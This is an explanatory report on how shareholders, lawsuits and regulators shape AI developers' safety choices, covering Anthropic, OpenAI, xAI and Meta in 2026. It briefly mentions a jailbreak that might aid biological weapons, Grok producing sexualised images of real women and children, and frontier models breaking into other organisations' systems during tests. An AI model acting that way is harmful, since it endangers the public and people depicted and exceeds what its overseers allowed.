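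To sue over a false statement, an investor must have bought or sold shares because of it, so someone who already owned shares and kept them usually has no claim. A claim is also harder to win if the company warned of the risk. Anthropic's prospectus mentions the June 2026 restrictions, so its new investors would struggle to argue that it had hidden the risk of another order.

### Suing directors who ignored a risk

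Directors may be liable if they ignore a serious risk to the company. Under the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case, the board must set up a way to learn about serious risks and must respond to the warnings it receives. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, for example by proving that the directors made no attempt at oversight or deliberately ignored a warning. A poor decision made after an honest discussion does not count as bad faith.

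In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case of this kind to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. Boeing's directors later settled a similar case over two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Their insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

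Anthropic's board already has a committee on safety and risk, so a shareholder could hardly claim that it had no system for overseeing those risks. A shareholder might have a stronger case if an investor sent the committee evidence that a jailbreak helped people make biological weapons, and the directors chose not to discuss it. The directors would not have to adopt the investor's preferred fix, but they would find it harder to say later that they had not known about the problem.

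### Could Amazon enforce Anthropic's public purpose?

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue over the directors' balancing duty. If the company is listed, they need $2 million of stock to sue, which was about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's listing price of $83.

Amazon's Class N stock passes this test because the shares do not need to carry votes. But Amazon may have agreed in a private contract not to sue, and it would have to meet the other conditions for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned the shares when the directors made the decision.

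A lawsuit would be much harder to win than to file, because directors usually satisfy their duty by making an informed and disinterested decision. In the Fable 5 dispute, the directors could have pointed to Anthropic's tests of weaker models. Even a judge who found a breach might only tell them to reconsider, since a court is badly placed to decide how a classifier should work. A lawsuit would also have taken far longer than the government, which acted in three days.

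The duty can also work against safety, because it requires directors to consider shareholders' financial interests. A hedge fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could argue that the board delayed a profitable model without considering the cost to shareholders. The fund would face the same difficulty as Amazon, and a board with good records of its reasoning would probably win against either.

OpenAI was not listed when its restructuring took effect in October 2025, so its shareholders would have needed to hold 2% of the shares to sue. Based on the value of Microsoft's stake, 2% would have cost about $10 billion, which only a few very large investors could have afforded.

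### The restrictions at SpaceX

An investor who wants SpaceX to make Grok safer has fewer options. Sen, Kerber and McGee report that SpaceX combines Musk's votes with strict rules on shareholder proposals and lawsuits. Bruce Herbert, an investment executive in Seattle, told them that the structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". Only Musk can dismiss himself, because he controls the class of stock that votes on his removal.

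Texas law lets a company incorporated there require shareholders to own $1 million of its stock or 3% of its voting shares before filing a proposal. The company can also set a minimum stake of up to 3% of its shares for derivative lawsuits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose the 3% maximum, a stake worth about $52.5 billion at the company's expected value of $1.75 trillion, according to Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks*. Almost no investor could therefore bring a Caremark-style claim that the directors failed to oversee Grok.

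SpaceX also sends many shareholder disputes to private arbitration and bars investors from combining their claims, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) describes. An investor who lost $5,000 because of a misleading statement about Grok's safety might have to spend far more than that to pursue the claim alone, whereas in a class action, thousands of people with small losses could have shared the cost.

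Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) quotes a letter in which pension and finance officials who run large public funds in New York and California called the arrangement "novel and extreme." SpaceX could reasonably tell an investor who regrets buying the shares that it disclosed the terms and nobody had to buy. But that answer doesn't help someone harmed by Grok, who never agreed to the terms and might have benefited if a shareholder had been able to object.

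### Did defeated resolutions help to change Meta?

Supporters of resolutions often argue that even failed ones matter, because they warn directors and prepare the way for regulation. Meta is a good test of this claim. *Shareholder challenges at Amazon, Meta and Twitter fail to gain majority support* (McIntyre, 2022) reports that shareholders were already complaining about harm to children at Meta's 2022 meeting, but their proposals failed to win a majority. Four years later, Meta agreed to some of the largest safety changes made by any social media company.

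The last defeat came on 27 May 2026. Shareholders with about $800 million of Meta stock had asked the board to consider linking executives' pay to improvements in child safety, according to Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026). The proposal received 3.4% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's shares it would have received 11.1%, so his control did not decide the result.

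In August, a few days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle claims by most US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, report a settlement of up to $16.8 billion with 47 states, while Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reports up to $17.1 billion and 29 states.

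Meta also agreed to change its products. Users under 18 will have a daily limit of two hours and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They will also no longer see how many people liked a post (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*). Parents can lift the time limits. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours (Asianet Newsable, *Meta Agrees To $17B Settlement In Social Media Addiction Trial*). The agreement needed the court's approval, and about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures.

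The states had much more leverage than the shareholders did. They could demand internal documents, question executives under oath and ask a court for damages. Meta said in July that four of the states could seek $1.4 trillion. If it saw even a 12% chance of having to pay a tenth of that, settling for $17 billion would have cost about the same, on average, as continuing the trial.

The timing also suggests that the lawsuits influenced the resolution more than the reverse. In March 2026 a New Mexico court had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, and a California court had found it liable for harm to young users. The shareholders cited both defeats in their campaign, along with more than 2,400 pending cases. Their warning about the cost was correct, but by then the cost was already public knowledge.

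Earlier resolutions may have helped in ways that are hard to detect. They regularly brought the subject to the directors' attention and gave campaigners a yearly occasion to publicise new evidence. A lawyer could also use them to show that the board had received warnings. But the states would very probably have sued without them, because their case depended on consumer protection law and Meta's own research. No published account of the settlement attributes any of its terms to the resolutions.

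Even a successful vote in May would have achieved much less than the settlement. The board would have studied a change to executives' pay and might then have decided against it. The settlement appoints an independent auditor who can inspect company information and report problems directly to the attorneys general.

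## Do investors want safety fixes or faster releases?

An investor who cares only about money will want a safety fix if it is likely to save more than it costs. Cheap fixes, such as a filter aimed at one jailbreak, often do. Delaying a new model for several months often doesn't, and investors have rarely asked for such a delay in public. A few people have invested in AI developers mainly to make them safer. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, was one of them, and he later said he thought he had failed.

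### What a fix is worth to an investor

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a new model and can fix it only by delaying the release. A cloud company that owns part of the developer and resells its models would gain from the fix if:

s(Δp·D − d) − m + Δp·L > 0

The 14.7% stake in this example is an estimate, published just before Anthropic's listing, of what Amazon would own afterwards. The other figures are invented.

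| Symbol | Meaning | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| s | The investor's share of the developer | 14.7% |
| Δp | How much the fix lowers the chance of a serious incident | 1 percentage point |
| D | What an incident would cost the developer | $100 billion |
| d | What the delay costs the developer | $2 billion |
| m | The cloud profit the investor loses during the delay | $0.1 billion |
| L | What an incident would cost the investor's own business | $30 billion |

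The fix saves the developer $1 billion on average (1% of $100 billion), but the delay costs it $2 billion. The investor bears 14.7% of the developer's $1 billion net loss, or $147 million, and loses another $100 million in cloud profit. But the fix also saves the investor's own business $300 million on average, leaving the investor about $53 million better off. The investor should therefore want a fix that the developer would rather avoid.

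If an incident would not hurt the investor's own business, L is zero and the fix costs the investor $247 million. A cloud company therefore has the strongest reason to press for safety when an incident would harm its own customers or lead them to blame the company.

An investor that only owns shares has no cloud profit to lose and no other business to protect, so m and L are both zero. Whether a fund like this owns 1% of the developer or 40%, it gains from the fix only if the fix lowers the chance of an incident by more than 2 percentage points. The same threshold applies to the developer itself. Giving such funds more votes would not make the developer more careful unless the funds thought the danger was greater than the developer's managers did.

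The cloud company in the example gains from any fix that lowers the chance by more than about 0.9 points. It would disagree with the developer about fixes that lower the chance by between 0.9 and 2 points, and would want more caution.

Buying more shares could make Amazon less willing to support the fix, because it would bear more of the cost of the delay. If Amazon converted all its Anthropic notes, it would own 23.6% of the company, and the same fix would cost it about $36 million. The notes already gain and lose value with Anthropic's shares, so 23.6% may be a better measure of Amazon's financial interest than its current stake.

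In practice nobody knows Δp, so two companies with identical interests could disagree about a fix. One might think a jailbreak adds a real danger, while the other thinks attackers could get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5.

### Harm to everyone else

The inequality leaves out harm to people who have no stake in the developer. Suppose the same incident would also cost hospitals, banks and the public $400 billion that no court would make the developer repay. The fix would save them $4 billion on average, twice the cost of the delay, but neither the developer nor the cloud company would count that saving.

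Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $3 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion and other people would bear the rest. Shareholders therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

Some investors bear part of the wider harm because they own shares in almost every large company. A large pension fund may own 1% of an AI developer and 1% of the hospitals, banks and shops that a cyberattack would damage. The law professor Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that funds like this have a financial reason to make oil companies pollute less, since climate change would reduce the value of their other investments. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose models could help criminals attack other companies.

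The last row of the next table assumes that the incident would cost other listed companies $300 billion. The other figures are the same as before.

| Investor | Gain or loss from the fix |
|---|---|
| Cloud company with 14.7%, exposed to an incident | $53 million gain |
| Cloud company with 14.7%, not exposed | $247 million loss |
| Cloud company with 23.6%, exposed | $36 million loss |
| Fund with 1% of the developer and no other shares | $10 million loss |
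| Fund with 1% of the developer and 1% of all other listed companies | $20 million gain |

A diversified fund may also lose less from the delay itself. If customers switch to a competing model for two months, the fund probably owns part of that competitor too.

However, the fund's manager gets very little of the gain. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn about $10,000 from an extra $20 million in the fund, less than a month's pay for a good safety researcher. The fund also owns shares in many companies that hope to make money by using AI, and a slower release might hurt them. It has no financial reason to prevent harm that doesn't affect a company's finances, such as the distress of someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

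The largest diversified asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have lately supported fewer shareholder proposals on social issues. They may have a financial interest in safer AI, but they have shown little public sign of acting on it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic's investors had to decide how to respond when a safety measure threatened the company's sales. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. At the end of February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which he said would stop every government contractor from using its models.

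Investors tried to calm Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026). Dario Amodei discussed it with several large investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Executives at the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

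The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban that would reach all Pentagon contractors. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, and some investors feared that other customers would avoid the company to stay out of trouble with the government. A few told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them. One person who knew about the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

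No investor is publicly reported to have asked Anthropic to drop its two limits. Some investors thought Amodei could not give in without alienating the employees and customers who admired his position. They seem to have treated the limits as part of the company's value, though they might have felt differently if sales had been falling.

Investors did little to defend the limits in public. In *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people who said that Jassy met Hegseth during the dispute and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. One investor said that speaking out might make things worse. Another said Anthropic had asked its backers to stay quiet, so their silence is poor evidence of what they thought.

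A trade association whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the government to object to the threatened designation, expressing concern about using such a measure in a contract dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic, and a company could support it without having any view on autonomous weapons.

Amazon had its own reasons to be careful, because it sells cloud services to the Pentagon and the safety measure could damage that business by angering an important customer. In the calculation above, the investor wanted more safety because an incident would damage its other business. A strategic investor's commercial ties can therefore give it a reason to press for one safeguard and make it reluctant to support another.

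The frustrated investors had some evidence for blaming Amodei's diplomacy. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that same week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But according to *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), emails that a court released in July indicate that Amodei and the Pentagon were really arguing about the limits. A more tactful chief executive might still have had to choose between the limits and the contract.

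Anthropic kept the limits and went to court. An appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider the 2–1 decision, as Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports.

The investors' worst fears did not come true. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, while the dispute continued. Investors were evidently willing to fund a company that had refused a large customer on principle, as long as its other customers kept buying.

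### xAI's investors and the image scandal

On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than planned. Investors included Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, Nvidia and Cisco. At the time, people on X were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok had also praised Hitler six months earlier.

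None of the investors is known to have objected in public or held back money, even though newspapers in several countries were already reporting on the images when the funding round was announced. The investors had probably agreed to the deal before the scandal became widely known, since a round of that size takes weeks to arrange. They might also have asked xAI privately to stop the images.

Governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January.

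xAI first allowed only paying subscribers to create images with Grok on X. This made users easier to identify, but also turned the feature into something people had to buy. On 14 January, after the bans and the British investigation, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It applied the rule to subscribers as well.

The timing strongly suggests that public officials forced the larger change. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and a national ban removes every customer in the country. Before officials intervened, xAI could keep the feature and lose little money, but afterwards keeping it could cost far more than removing it. Investors who cared only about profit then had a reason to want the fix, though they had done nothing publicly to create it.

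The scandal did not obviously hurt them. In February SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of about $250 billion, up from a reported $230 billion in the January funding round. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

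He said no particular incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also stopped releasing some new advanced models to the general public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

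Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Across about 13.3 billion shares, the rise added roughly $194 billion to the company's value. Amazon's stake gained about $28 billion on paper.

The rise in Anthropic's shares has several possible explanations besides investors rewarding the company for being careful. Shares in AI companies were recovering that day, and Anthropic's had already risen in the previous session after falling 26.5% in the first four days following the listing, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was also adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

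The delay was not entirely news either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had mentioned it in its October registration statement. The company wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and listed this as a business risk. Anyone who had read that part of the filing would have taken the delay into account before 30 November.

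The cost of the delay would have been too small to detect in the share price anyway, because the price moved by several percent on most days. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so six weeks of sales at that rate would be worth about $7.8 billion. Losing that much value would have lowered the share price by only about 0.6%, and the actual loss was probably smaller because Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

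The share price rose, so investors did not panic or treat a short delay as a sign that Anthropic had stopped trying to make money. No large shareholder seems to have objected publicly. The following day Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, advised clients to buy the shares and expected them to rise by another 13%, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

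Amazon's reaction is unknown. It had no vote on the decision and could not yet sell its shares, so the market price that day came from the minority of shares that people could trade.

Some investors may like a slower pace for reasons largely unrelated to safety. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending so much on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Industry-wide limits could also help whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

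Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up, because nobody else saw the original training schedule and Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches also notes that the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so it already had new products to sell.

Anthropic had also sounded less willing to make sacrifices when it was raising money from investors. Zvi Mowshowitz thought its registration statement played down how much it would sacrifice for safety and presented a slower pace as something the whole industry would have to adopt together (thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A month later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. Perhaps its founders felt freer to do so once the company had raised the money and they held 50.1% of the votes.

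### OpenAI's search for money

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That month, OpenAI also set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

Investors were not eager to fund OpenAI. By early December the company had lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, but it was still struggling to close the round, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

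The reported complaints were about money. OpenAI had made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, and investors found its accounts hard to understand. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. Neither article mentions an investor who refused to invest because of the shelved model or the break-in at Hugging Face.

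Safety may have mattered to investors indirectly. Landymore reports that shares in AI companies had fallen partly because investors feared a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats' success in the midterm elections. The summer's incidents had made stricter rules more likely. An investor worried about those rules might pay less for a stake in OpenAI without asking it to change a model.

Shelving the model could also have lowered the price, since OpenAI gave up the sales it would have brought. Investors would then have been punishing OpenAI for its caution. There is no direct evidence for this, and the losses explain the lower price well enough.

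This was a rare chance for investors to press for safety. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had raised $122 billion and could easily have turned away a demanding investor, but by December it badly needed the money. SoftBank, which had once made part of its funding depend on a new legal structure, was expected to invest again. It could have asked for outside testing before each release and had a good chance of getting it. Published reports describe investors using their stronger position only to get a lower price, though the final contracts may contain undisclosed terms.

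### Investors who bought in for safety

Jaan Tallinn became worried about advanced AI before most technology investors had thought about it. He was an early investor in the British company DeepMind and served as a director. He wanted to be close to the people building the technology so he could talk to them about its dangers. He also hoped that money from people like him would leave less room for investors who cared only about profit.

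The inequality above does not describe someone like Tallinn, because he also counted harm to people who owned no shares, so he might support a fix that reduced the value of his investment. But his stake was small, so he had to persuade the founders, and that could work only while they controlled the company.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders were worried about safety too, and made Google promise to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used their technology. Google never named the board's members. According to later press accounts, the board met in 2015 at the offices of Musk's company SpaceX and does not seem to have met again.

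The sale also ended Tallinn's role as an owner. Once Google had all the shares, it no longer needed to listen to DeepMind's former investors, who had no obvious way to make it keep its promise. The founders stayed on as employees and spent years seeking more independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting it.

DeepMind's founders reportedly also got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. Google later made a similar commitment in its AI principles, which ruled out weapons, but removed it in February 2025. Google has built other safety teams and review committees inside DeepMind, and some may be more useful than the ethics board would have been, but Google can change or close them whenever it likes.

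Tallinn tried again with Anthropic, leading its first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so he had less need to persuade them of its importance. Asianet Newsable still named him among Anthropic's investors just before the company listed in November 2026.

In 2023 he told Semafor that he was glad Anthropic took safety seriously, but that it also added a competitor to the AI race. He thought his attempt to make AI safer by investing in it had failed. That March he had signed an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful models for six months, and Anthropic did not stop.

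Tallinn may be too hard on himself. Anthropic's founders were well connected and would probably have found the money elsewhere, so his investment may have done little to speed up the race. He may even have helped a little if he took the place of an investor who would have pushed for faster releases. He can also spend his profits on safety research, as he has done for years. But Anthropic later needed far more money than safety-minded investors could provide. The round he invested in raised $124 million, while the company's listing raised $81 billion.

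### The case that safety pays

Many people in the industry think investors don't need to choose between safety and profit. They argue that customers prefer models they can trust, that talented people want to work for responsible companies, and that a serious accident would be very expensive. If they are right, an investor who wants the highest return should also want good safeguards.

Amodei has made the most detailed version of this argument. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it because it helps them attract people. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes at length from Amodei's November essay, where he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of such a practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then nearly always become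 more interested in the practice.

There is some independent evidence that the public can reward a safety measure. During the Pentagon dispute, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and supporters chalked thank-you messages outside Anthropic's offices. Reuters reported that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks. Most of that growth probably came from businesses that liked its coding tools, but the dispute did not drive those customers away.

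Accidents can also be costly. Anthropic warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 showed that a government can take away a product even when the developer thinks a flaw is minor. A careful investor would count both risks as part of D.

But customers can dislike a safeguard as much as they like a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz lists Fable's rules on keeping customers' data among the reasons Anthropic had a difficult third quarter. Customers notice when a model stores their data or refuses a harmless request, but not when a filter prevents an attack.

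The incidents of 2026 also did surprisingly little commercial damage. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its May break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Two months later, Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing in history. Investors may have judged correctly that these incidents caused little lasting harm, but the experience would have given them little reason to pay much for prevention.

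Lawsuits are a limited deterrent too. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and if it does, it still has to prove that the developer was at fault. In the largest disasters, the damage could far exceed everything the developer owns.

A developer also bears only part of the cost when its model causes an accident. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could lead to a public backlash and strict new rules for everyone (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Suppose an accident at any one of four developers would cost each of them $50 billion. If one developer spent $1 billion to lower its chance of an accident by one percentage point, it would save itself $500 million on average and save its three competitors $1.5 billion. The developer would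 lose money even though the industry as a whole would gain.

An investor with equal stakes in all four developers would want each of them to spend the money. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia come closest, since each has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. They could ask both companies to adopt the same safeguard, though competition authorities might object if they used their influence to coordinate the companies' release dates.

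A law could solve the problem without investors' help. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more powerful new model to help build the next one. During that time, researchers could look for dangerous behaviour that the model might pass on to its successor. Anthropic plans to try this on its own first, with a wait of only 14 days.
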